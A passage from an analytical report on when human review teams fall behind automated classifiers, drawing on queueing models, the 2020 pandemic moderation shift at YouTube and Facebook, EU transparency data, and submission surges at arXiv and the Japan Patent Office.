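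The worked example with a sixth reviewer shows how two steady states can arise. In the normal state, 5.71 cases a minute reach the team. Suppose the six reviewers finish 7.2 cases a minute (50 seconds per review) when few are waiting, slow down steadily once more than 20 are waiting, and finish only 5.2 a minute (69 seconds per review) when 60 or more are waiting. Suppose also that each waiting case has a 0.5% chance a minute of expiring, which makes the classifier's verdict final.

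On a quiet day, utilisation is 79% and about two cases are waiting. If a burst raises the queue to 40, the team still finishes cases faster than they arrive, and the queue shrinks. Above about 55 cases, the slower team can't keep up, and the queue grows until it reaches about 102, when cases expire fast enough to stop the growth.

In this bad steady state, the average wait is about 18 minutes, and 9% of escalated cases expire without a review. Automating those cases raises the error cost from 0.50 to about 0.93 per arriving case. Arrivals, staff and classifier are the same as in the good state, and only the starting backlog is different.

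Drift could easily push the team from one state to the other. During drift, 6.83 cases a minute need review, and the tipping point falls to about 30 waiting cases. Even without a slowdown, about 16 cases would be waiting on average at that load, so an ordinary cluster of arrivals could take the queue past 30 if drift lasted for hours. If the backlog is above 55 when the classifier recovers, it stays high, but an operator who looked only at the classifier would conclude that the problem was over.

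If cases cannot expire, the queue in the bad state keeps growing until someone intervenes. The stability test therefore has to use the team's speed under a long backlog. A manager who timed reviews on a quiet day would calculate a capacity of 7.2 and think the system safe, but capacity under a long backlog is 5.2, which is below the arrival rate of 5.71.

*The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems* (2015) finds the same pattern when only customers who have waited need longer service. If longer service for every customer would overload the system, the queue tends to settle in one of two states, either with some servers free or with all servers busy and customers giving up as fast as the excess arrives.

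Dong, Feldman and Yom-Tov recommend limiting admissions to keep the system out of the bad state. In the example, raising the threshold so that only 5 cases a minute reached the team would bring the queue back below the tipping point in about 80 minutes, after which the system would return to the good state on its own. During those 80 minutes, the loss from errors would be about 1.1 per arriving case, more than the 0.93 of the bad state, because the classifier would decide more cases immediately while others still expired in the queue. The organisation would accept this temporary increase to get back to 0.50. A threshold that rises automatically with the backlog would limit admissions earlier, whereas one fixed at T̄(θ) keeps sending cases to a team that is slowing down.

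## What happened when real review systems ran short of people

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the largest social platforms sent moderators home and let software decide more cases without human review. The main change was the loss of reviewers rather than a sudden decline in the classifiers, so the episode is the closest public test of what happens when review capacity falls below the mandatory workload.

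An operator in that position can either let the backlog grow or automate cases too risky for its tolerance. In the worked example, losing two of the five reviewers would cut capacity from 6.0 cases a minute to 3.6. To keep the queue stable in the normal state, the operator would have to raise the threshold from 0.234 to at least 0.329. Losses from automated errors would then be at least 1.34 per arriving case, nearly three times the tolerance of 0.5.

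### YouTube's removals and appeals

In March 2020, YouTube told creators that its systems would start removing some suspect videos without human review. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) later explained that the company knew some of these videos would break no rules. It accepted those errors because removing only as many videos as its remaining reviewers could check, though more accurate, would have left more harmful videos up.

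Both options automate the cases that people no longer have time to review. One keeps unreviewed videos up by default, and the other removes them. YouTube chose removal because it considered missed harm worse than wrongful removal. For violent extremism and child safety, it openly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled. In the model's terms, YouTube raised its tolerance for wrongful removals to reduce missed harm.

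MyJoyOnline gives the number of appeals before and after the change. For removals in the first quarter, TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million and Tubefilter (2020) gives 6.1 million. Only the lower figure is consistent with YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled. The last two rows of the table are derived from the others.

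| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 163,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | about 0.7% | about 1.4% |

Creators appealed a little under 3% of removals in both quarters but won twice as often in the second, which is good evidence that removals had become less accurate. Appeals don't show the true error rate, because most creators never appeal. Creators also had less reason to appeal once YouTube stopped issuing strikes (penalties that build up against a channel) for unreviewed removals unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. That change was sensible in itself, because it made wrongful removals less harmful to creators.

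Appeals replaced only a small part of the checking people had done. YouTube's reviewers clear millions of software-flagged videos in a normal quarter, while appeals restored about 163,000 in spring 2020. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the other flagged videos the software wrongly removed.

The evidence on delay is weaker. YouTube warned in its March notice, quoted in Techdirt's *YouTube Warns That, Thanks To Covid-19, It's Handing Over More Content Moderation*, that appeals would take longer. Its later account mentions extra staff to review appeals quickly but gives no waiting times.

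### Facebook's results by category

Facebook's removals rose in some categories and fell steeply in others. The company blamed the falls on having fewer reviewers, in Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) gives most of the figures below, which count posts that Facebook removed or otherwise acted on:

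| Category | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | −46% |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | −79% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | +10% |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | −52% |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | −41% |
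| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | +134% |
| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million | +38% |

The results were uneven partly because reviewers could do only some of their work from home. In Facebook's *Press Call Transcript* (2020), Guy Rosen, the company's head of integrity, explained that very graphic posts were hard to moderate with family members nearby, so Facebook brought a few reviewers back to offices to handle them. By August most reviewers were working again, but Rosen had no exact figure for the capacity lost. The capacity theorem assumes that reviewers are interchangeable. When they are not, each kind of case has its own capacity boundary, so a team can have ample capacity for hate speech but far too little for self-injury.

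Lost capacity does not explain all of the falls. Facebook had acted on 5 million suicide and self-injury posts in the last quarter of 2019. About four fifths of the drop from that figure to 911,000 had happened by the end of March, and reviewers went home only during that month. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* also lists a later revision to Facebook's figures for this category. Instagram's 79% fall is a clearer case because it did not continue an earlier decline. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), the data sheet that accompanied the results, puts Instagram's count for early 2020 above those of the two previous quarters.

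The rise in hate speech removals is just as hard to interpret. Rosen attributed it to wider automation in several languages, including Spanish, Arabic and Burmese. A journalist on the call suggested that people stuck at home might also have been posting more hate speech, as French campaign groups had reported. Prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts, could help to separate the two explanations. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020) contains the first such figure for hate speech, 0.10% to 0.11%, but it covers July to September, and there is no spring figure to compare it with.

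For two other categories, graphic violence and adult nudity, Facebook stopped calculating prevalence that spring because it prioritized removing harmful posts. The same people decide cases and audit decisions, as in Deng's fraud simulations, so an operator that is short of reviewers may no longer know its error rate just when it automates more.

Facebook also lost most of the information that appeals normally provide. It could not always offer appeals, and their number fell almost to zero. A manager who used appeals to track errors would have seen an apparent large drop in errors. Users could still register disagreement, and staff looked for patterns in these responses and restored posts where they found mistakes. In the terrorism category, Facebook restored 533,000 posts without an appeal, equal to about 6% of the posts it acted on there that quarter. Restorations without an appeal rose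 sharply, partly because they now included cases that would previously have gone through one.

Neither company published the length of its review queue. They had too few reviewers, so they automated more decisions and made more errors, which are harder to count than waiting cases. The episode fits the capacity theorem, but it does not show how far beyond the boundary either platform was.

### How Facebook modelled its queues

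*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a detailed simulator of Facebook's review system, which the company used to test changes before making them. Ordinary experiments work badly on such a system because reviewers handle several queues, and a change to one affects the others.

Facebook's review jobs come from user reports, classifier flags, and other jobs, as when a report about a page leads to separate jobs for its posts. Two users who report the same post can create two jobs. The worked example has a single stream of cases, and the threshold controls how many reach reviewers. At Facebook, raising a classifier's threshold would not stop users from filing reports, so the operator would also need a rule for deciding some reports automatically.

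The system sorts jobs into queues by attributes such as language, region and suspected violation. Each reviewer can work on only some of these queues and takes the highest-priority job available. Jobs can move to another queue, or pause and reopen later, as with videos that need repeated checks. A job's priority can change while it waits, for example when a post starts to spread quickly.

QUEST replays historical jobs one at a time, using the recorded review times, the reviewers' actual log-in hours and the number of views each post received. Users can add jobs, remove reviewers or change the routing. The simulator predicts the number of open jobs, the time from arrival to verdict, utilisation, and how much harm reviewers prevent for the time they spend.

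One example moves a queue of posts to a review centre in Texas:

| | Reviewer hours | Hours of work | Utilisation | Mean time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 1,660 | 1,601 | 96.4% | 189 seconds |
| After the move | 1,660 | 1,653 | 99.6% | 1,343 seconds |

About 3% more work makes the average job take seven times as long. The rule that waits grow roughly as 1/(1 − ρ) gives a similar answer. Spare time falls from 59 hours to 7, so the wait should grow by a factor of about 8.4. The total time grows by less because the review itself takes no longer. A simulator built from queues should follow queueing theory, so this agreement is more a check on the arithmetic than evidence about Facebook's actual review system.

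The researchers also tested two ways of assigning reviewers to three groups of queues. One ranked the groups strictly. The other, a mixed rule, reserved 40% of assignments for the middle group, which held few of the most valuable jobs. Strict ranking prevented more harm per hour when capacity was low. With more reviewers, the mixed rule did better because its other 60% of assignments reached valuable jobs in the lowest-ranked group sooner. The best way to divide work can therefore change when reviewers leave, even if the posts stay the same.

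The accuracy of QUEST's predictions is hard to judge because Makhijani and colleagues do not publish a comparison of predicted and observed queues, although they say the simulator calculates results for both historical and simulated data. Their graphs use simulated data, and they hide the scales to protect company information. The paper is good evidence of how Facebook organised its reviews, but weak evidence that the simulator could have predicted a shock like that of March 2020.

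One assumption of standard queueing theory is that jobs arrive at the rate reviewers can process them. Makhijani and colleagues state that this does not hold at Facebook, but they do not give the size of the mismatch. They also warn that a low-priority queue can starve, meaning that its jobs wait indefinitely while reviewers handle more urgent ones. The urgent queues can then have short waits even though the system as a whole is overloaded.

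### What European disclosures add

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish figures on moderators, automated decisions and appeals. Platforms have had to use a common format since the reports for July to December 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the first set from eight social platforms. The companies' own figures for their automated systems include these:

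| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Accuracy is normally the share of all verdicts that are right, precision the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall the share of rule-breaking posts that the software catches. Accuracy is close to useless when violations are rare. If one post in 1,000 breaks the rules, software that catches half of the violations and makes no other mistakes is still right 99.95% of the time.

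Platforms may also calculate recall in different ways. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content TikTok acted on in the same six months, and that 97.6% of these automated decisions later proved correct. Both percentages match figures in the table, which suggests that TikTok's recall is the share of *discovered* violations that software handled. If so, this official statistic leaves out every violation that nobody found, which is the selective-labels problem.

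TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today (2026), 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024. Its reported accuracy fell from 99.2% in the first half of 2025 (TikTok, 2025) to 97.6% in the first half of 2026. The staff cuts may not explain this apparent tripling of errors, because the 2026 figures were the first to include comments, removals rose from 27.8 million to about 112 million, and TikTok may also have changed its definition of accuracy. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the smaller team fell behind or better software had reduced its work.

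TikTok removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. People were involved in the other 6.1 million or so, which is roughly 13 per moderator per working day. Moderators presumably do far more than this, but the removal figures leave out other work, such as reviews that end with a post staying up. Without data on that work, nobody can calculate the escalation rate or the speed of review.

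Decision times are also hard to interpret. The EU's public database of moderation decisions records when a user created a post and when the platform acted on it. Trujillo and colleagues found a median gap of 372 days at Pinterest. This gap doesn't measure time spent in the review queue, because a post can go unnoticed for a year and then be reviewed in minutes. X reported making practically all its decisions without automation on the day the post appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. TikTok cut its median response time to trusted flaggers (organisations whose reports get priority) by 20 hours. The team may have become faster, or TikTok may have moved people from other queues.

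Even the basic counts differ between the platforms' reports and the database. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on user content on its own initiative under its terms and conditions, but the database contains only 170,000 such decisions. TikTok reported 259 million, and the database contains 169 million.

Appeals are better evidence of individual mistakes than of the overall error rate. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed under the Act. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that reviews disputes, disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report May 2026* (2026). People tend to contest decisions they think are wrong, so neither percentage applies to all decisions. Eligible disputes at the Appeals Centre rose ninefold between April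 2025 and March 2026, but greater awareness of the service could explain much of that growth, so it does not show that moderation got worse.

Measuring the capacity boundary directly would require at least four figures for the same queue and period: how many cases arrived, what share went to people, how fast reviewers worked when busy, and how much harm automated errors did at each risk score. According to the contents Maynard lists in a public dashboard of 33 services, the common EU format covers notices, actions, appeals, accuracy and staff numbers, but not escalation rates or review speeds. Staff numbers are a poor substitute for the missing figures. Makhijani and colleagues found that hours at work did not match hours of review, so they had to estimate productive time partly from mouse and keyboard activity.

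### Fraud alerts and AI agents

Banks seldom publish how many fraud or money-laundering alerts are waiting for an analyst, so there is less evidence about banks than about social platforms. The fraud studies by Deng and by Alves and colleagues relied on simulation, and neither observed a bank's backlog during a staff shortage.

The problem is recognised for AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in several steps, but measurements of working review queues are scarce. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for Australia's industry department, lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one way such systems can fail. According to the framework, agents work best in programming, where automatic checks expose errors quickly, and struggle most in fields without such checks, such as law, where a qualified practitioner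 has to assess the output. If so, agents need the most human review in fields where each review is slow and few people can do it.

Agents could make part of the boundary easier to measure. The software that runs an agent can include approval checkpoints, where the agent stops until a person approves the next action. Operators could calculate the arrival rate and waiting time from a log of each request and response. If the log also recorded when the reviewer opened each request, they could calculate the speed of review. They would still have to audit a sample of the actions that needed no approval.

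## Ways back inside the boundary: staff, intake, classifier and tolerance

An organisation past the capacity boundary has to raise its review capacity, mμ, or lower the required review rate, Λ_req. It can raise capacity by hiring reviewers or speeding up reviews, and lower the required rate by reducing arrivals, improving the classifier, reducing drift or loosening the error tolerance. In the worked example at ε = 0.4, the five reviewers can finish 6.0 reviews a minute, but 6.31 are required.

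The table shows how much each quantity would have to change if the organisation changed nothing else. The values in the first column of figures only bring the team to the boundary, where delay has no limit. Those in the second give an average of ten minutes from arrival to verdict if arrivals are steady, which requires about 0.1 reviews a minute of spare capacity. Those in the third let the team keep pace with the drift workload of 7.13, however long drift lasts.

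| What changes | At present | To reach the boundary | For ten minutes to a verdict | To keep up in a long drift | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reviewers | 5 | 5.26 | 5.34 | 5.94 | The employer |
| Time per review | 50 s | 47.6 s | 46.8 s | 42.1 s | Reviewers, and people whose cases get less care |
| Arrivals a minute | 10 | 9.5 | 9.35 | 8.4 | People who are turned away |
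| Expected error cost at every score | – | 17% lower | 22% lower | 53% lower | Developers, and reviewers who supply labels |
| Tolerance per arriving case | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.85 | People harmed by automated errors |

One full-time hire is enough for all three columns, because six reviewers can finish 7.2 cases a minute. The average wait would then be about 46 seconds at a steady load. If a drift lasted for days, the average time to a verdict would rise to roughly 14 minutes.

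Hiring a sixth reviewer is a better choice than loosening the tolerance to 0.51, unless the reviewer costs more than about 25 a minute, or twelve times the fee for one review. Loosening the tolerance adds only 1.1 a minute to losses from errors, but it leaves about 59 cases in the system, and their delay costs about 30 a minute, compared with 5 for a team of six.

The table omits drift reduction because it cannot solve the problem alone. At ε = 0.4, the normal workload is 6.10, so the five reviewers would fall behind even if drift never came back. At ε = 0.5, where the normal workload is 5.71, removing drift would more than quadruple the spare capacity.

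The figure of 9.5 arrivals assumes that the missing cases have the same mix of scores as the rest. If the organisation could keep out only cases that people would have reviewed, it would need to keep out just 0.37 a minute. Each harmless case kept out adds about 0.16 reviews, because a tolerance per arriving case permits less total loss when fewer cases arrive.

A safe default either holds the excess cases or refuses them. Holding them changes neither side of the inequality and leaves people waiting. Refusing them shortens the queue, but if wrongful refusals count towards ε, this helps only if they add less than about 2.5 to it per refused case. If they add 1 on average, the organisation would have to refuse about 0.5 cases a minute, or 5% of applicants.

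### Choosing the threshold and the staff together

The table changes one quantity at a time, but the best threshold and the best number of reviewers depend on each other. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, treat the two as one decision. In their model of content moderation, an AI filter first takes the posts it rates as safest out of review. The platform assigns the remaining posts to reviewers at random, and a second model sorts each reviewer's posts into predicted classes, such as hate speech against a protected group.

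Filtering out more posts before human review reduces hiring or congestion but lets more violations through. The planner chooses the filtering level and the number of reviewers that minimise the total cost of filtering, hiring and congestion, given how well the models predict. Lee and colleagues find that ordinary measures of prediction quality reflect this total accurately only when filtering or hiring costs dominate. When congestion matters too, the planner would normally have to simulate the whole queue for every combination of filtering level and staffing. Lee and colleagues instead use a much simpler simulation of reflected Brownian motion, a random path that cannot fall below zero and approximates the backlog of a team near full load.

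The worked example shows how the two choices interact. Suppose the operator has no fixed tolerance, cannot see drift, and picks the threshold with the lowest total cost for each team size:

| Reviewers | Best fixed threshold | Cost a minute before wages | Saving from the last hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27 | 22.2 | – |
| 6 | 0.24 | 20.7 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 20.0 | 0.7 |

If each extra reviewer costs 1 a minute on top of the review fee, the operator should hire a sixth but not a seventh, and lower the threshold to 0.24. Hiring without moving the threshold would lose part of the benefit. A tolerance of 0.4 fixes the threshold in each state, so the operator can choose only the number of reviewers. The workload is then heavier, and a seventh reviewer is worth hiring because they save about 2 a minute in delay costs, more than the extra 1 a minute they cost.

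The order in which reviewers take cases also matters, but it cannot move the boundary. Lee and colleagues note that any rule that keeps a reviewer busy whenever work is waiting is stable if the load is below capacity. Their scheduling rule gives priority to the predicted class where the penalty for delay is rising fastest relative to the time a review takes. The rule also allows for mistakes in the predictions. If a third of the posts labelled hate speech are really spam, the penalty for that queue is a weighted average of the penalties for hate speech and spam. In a simulation with ten classes, this rule beat the best of 672 versions of a deep reinforcement learning method.

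Random assignment spreads upsetting material fairly, but it gives each reviewer a separate queue, which lengthens waits. With six reviewers at ε = 0.4, the average wait would be nearly six minutes, compared with 46 seconds if they shared one queue.

### Loosening an error allowance to fit the staff

Some systems make the tolerance depend on the available staff. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) proposes this for conformal prediction, the method used in the lung cancer study. With a separate cut-off for each class, the set of plausible labels contains the true label for at least 1 − α of fraudulent payments and at least 1 − α of legitimate ones. The system decides a case alone if the set holds exactly one label, and sends it to a person if the set holds both labels or neither.

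If this sends people more cases than they can finish, Singh and colleagues raise α until the share that goes to review, r(α), fits the review capacity. This keeps the same kind of guarantee but at a lower level. If α goes from 10% to 20%, the sets must contain the true label for at least 80% of frauds instead of 90%, so the system could approve up to a fifth of all frauds without review. Raising α therefore loosens the error tolerance, and the queue stays short because the victims of fraud bear more of the risk.

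Even the weaker guarantee may not hold. The usual proof assumes that α is fixed before anyone looks at the data, but this method chooses α based on how many cases the cut-offs send to review. The proof also requires new cases to resemble the ones used to set the cut-offs, so it no longer applies under drift, which is when an organisation is most likely to be short of reviewers.

Raising α can also increase the workload. Suppose a classifier separated fraud from legitimate payments perfectly. At α = 10%, the cut-offs would still exclude the true label in about 10% of cases, and a person would have to review the resulting empty sets. At 20%, twice as many cases would go to review. A larger α reduces the workload only while most reviewed cases have two plausible labels, so an operator should plot r(α) before raising α.

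In tests on 15 public datasets with α at 10%, the version that also controls costs sent an average of 71.9% of cases to people, and the plain version sent 38.3%. At ten arrivals a minute, the first version would need 7.2 reviews a minute and the plain version 3.8, so the five reviewers could support only the plain version. The first version has the lower reported average cost, 0.021 per case against 0.143, but these figures appear to leave out the review fee, since reviewing 71.9% of cases at even 0.1 each would alone cost 0.07 per case. With the fee included, the plain version is cheaper if a review costs more than about 0.36.

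### Why extra capacity buys so little time

These calculations all assume a fixed arrival rate. If the rate keeps growing, the organisation needs to know how long a remedy will last. Hiroki Naito works this out in *Flow-by-Flow* for patents, court filings and academic papers, where anyone can submit and generative AI makes submissions easy to produce.

Let the load be the number of submissions multiplied by the review time each one needs, and let it grow at a compound rate g. Capacity starts at s times the load and grows in a straight line, by a fraction a of its starting level each year. Load overtakes capacity at the time t* that satisfies

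t* = [ln s + ln(1 + a t*)] / ln(1 + g)

Doubling capacity adds only as much time as the load takes to double. If the load grows 30% a year and there is no further hiring, that is ln 2 / ln 1.3 = 0.693/0.262, or 2.6 years. A permanent 95% cut in the load adds only 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate to 15% multiplies whatever time is left by about 1.9.

In the worked example at ε = 0.4, the sixth reviewer would be enough for about six months at 30% growth, and a seventh would add about seven months. If the organisation instead expanded the team of six at a steady pace of one person a year, it would cross the boundary after about 14 months.

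The formula is simple algebra, so the argument depends on its premises. Hiring can keep up if it also grows 30% a year, which a small team can manage for a while but is hard to sustain in a profession that requires years of training. Naito also assumes that every submission needs accountable review. A fraud or moderation system can automate a growing share of cases if its classifier improves enough. In the example, offsetting one year of 30% growth would require the expected error cost at every score to fall by about 54%.

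Here too, it matters whether the tolerance limits losses per case or in total. After 30% growth, a tolerance of 0.4 per arriving case requires 8.2 reviews a minute, which seven reviewers can manage. Keeping total losses to their present 4 a minute requires 8.7 reviews a minute and therefore eight reviewers.

### The surges at arXiv and the Japan Patent Office

Both of the submission surges that Naito cites happened, but they put different amounts of pressure on reviewers.

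Volunteer moderators check that research papers are suitable before the preprint server arXiv publishes them. arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions therefore grew by under 10% a year over the first eight years and about 40% a year over the next two. At 40% a year, doubling the moderators' capacity would absorb only two years of growth. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, so the extra work reached staff and moderators immediately.

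Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap. Rejected papers count towards the limit because they also take moderators' time, according to The Insider. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that there were about 42,000 new papers in October, 4% more than in September. One month is too short to judge the policy, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived in October without it. The limit affects only people who would otherwise have submitted more than two papers a month, and the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit.

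The Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026) confirms the spike, with 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, up from 30,507 in November and 169% more than a year earlier. But a Japanese patent application goes to an examiner only when someone requests examination, which can happen up to three years after filing. The office later reported 18,481 examination requests for December and 17,861 for January, both lower than a year earlier.

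So the surge had not reached the examiners by January. Jones Day's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026) likewise found no major change in the time to a first decision, which averaged 9.1 months. Requesting examination for all of the roughly 51,600 extra applications would add 23% to a year's requests, but applicants may drop many of them first. The trade press linked the spike to AI-assisted drafting, but one month of filings is not enough to establish the cause or estimate an annual growth rate.

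### What a cap on intake would do

Since growth matters more than the starting level, Naito proposes to limit what enters review. Besides capping its examiners' hours, the office gives each verified person an allowance of submissions. A limit on numbers alone would encourage people to put more into each submission, so the office also scores its bulk from features that software can count:

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

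Each x is a count, such as claims, pages or references, divided by the median for past submissions. Each w is a weight. An application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 8 if the weights are 1. Ordinary submissions score 1 and go straight to the queue.

Heavier submissions require a verified person to spend time. In the illustration, someone waits at an office for two hours multiplied by the ratio of the submission's score to a threshold, so a submission at eight times the threshold takes 16 hours. Naito presents the waiting room as proof that such a rule is possible and does not recommend it.

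A simulation compared this package with hiring and training alone, using 100,000 random combinations of assumptions. Volume grew by 10% to 27% a year, and review time per submission by 10% to 40%. The limit allowed volume to double at most. At first the score removed 50% to 95% of the load, but its effect faded over 5 to 50 years as applicants learned to avoid it.

In the median case, load overtook capacity in year five with hiring alone and in year eight with the package. The median gain was three years. The package kept load within capacity longer than hiring alone in 91.2% of the combinations, but that percentage applies only to the chosen ranges and is not the probability that the policy would work.

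The result depends heavily on how long the score stays effective, and nobody has data on this because no office has tried it. If the effect fades within about six years, the package outlasts hiring in fewer than half of the combinations. Naito accepts that applicants with AI tools might learn to beat the score within one or two years. At moderate growth, the package would then do worse than hiring more often than it would do better, because the simulation assumes that running the package diverts money from reviewers.

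The limit on submission numbers is more robust. If it diverts no money from hiring, it never does worse than hiring alone. If review time per submission also stops growing, the limit keeps load within capacity for all 30 simulated years. arXiv's recent growth of 40% is above the assumed range, which favours a limit there.

Neither measure ends the shortage when review times keep growing. In year ten, the median share of demand beyond capacity is 82% with hiring alone and 50% with the package. By year 20 it is above 90% either way.

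### Who gets turned away

The obvious objection to a cap is that it denies people access. Even a cap that lets everyone submit can make them wait years for an answer, and Naito acknowledges that international patent rules forbid unreasonable delay. A cap is even harder to justify in courts, because the parties have a right to be heard. In 2007 the US patent office tried a milder limit, on the number of claims per application, and withdrew it two years later after a legal challenge.

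The burden would also be unequal, because waiting is hardest for people who are disabled, live far away or cannot take time off, while a company can pay someone else to wait. At a wage of 30 an hour, the base waiting time would have to exceed 166 hours to deter an application that has twice the threshold score and is worth 10,000 to its owner. The rule would mainly stop low-value submissions, which include mass-produced filings but also modest inventions by people with little money.

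Leaving intake open does not guarantee anyone a proper review, because an overloaded system rations reviews anyway, as the large platforms did in 2020. An explicit cap at least shows who is losing out and gives them a rule to challenge. That is a good argument for trying per-person limits at journals and preprint servers, where a rejected author can publish elsewhere. The argument is much weaker for courts, and it barely applies to fraud screening, because a bank cannot ask its customers to make fewer payments.

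### Adding a second automated checker

A second AI system can check the first one's decisions, and if it reduces errors, the effect is the same as using a better classifier. Naito objects that a fallible checker needs checking itself, and that a person who approves its output without looking has not reviewed anything. These objections do not rule out all automated checking, because the worked example already tolerates some errors.

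At ε = 0.4, a checker would need to catch only about one in six of the classifier's errors at every score, with no false alarms, to bring the five reviewers back to the boundary. False alarms would raise that target. For example, flagging 2% of correct automated decisions would add 0.08 reviews a minute.

But overall accuracy is a poor guide here, as it is in the platforms' reports. If each error costs 100, the classifier is wrong on only about 1% of the cases it automates at this tolerance, so a checker that agreed with every verdict would be about 99% accurate without catching any errors. Two models trained on similar data may well fail on the same cases, particularly when fraudsters invent a method that appears in neither model's training data.

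The organisation therefore has to measure how many of the classifier's errors the checker catches, and only people can supply the correct answers. A random audit of 1,000 automated cases would take the whole team nearly three hours and find about ten errors, too few to distinguish a checker that catches one in six errors from one that catches none.
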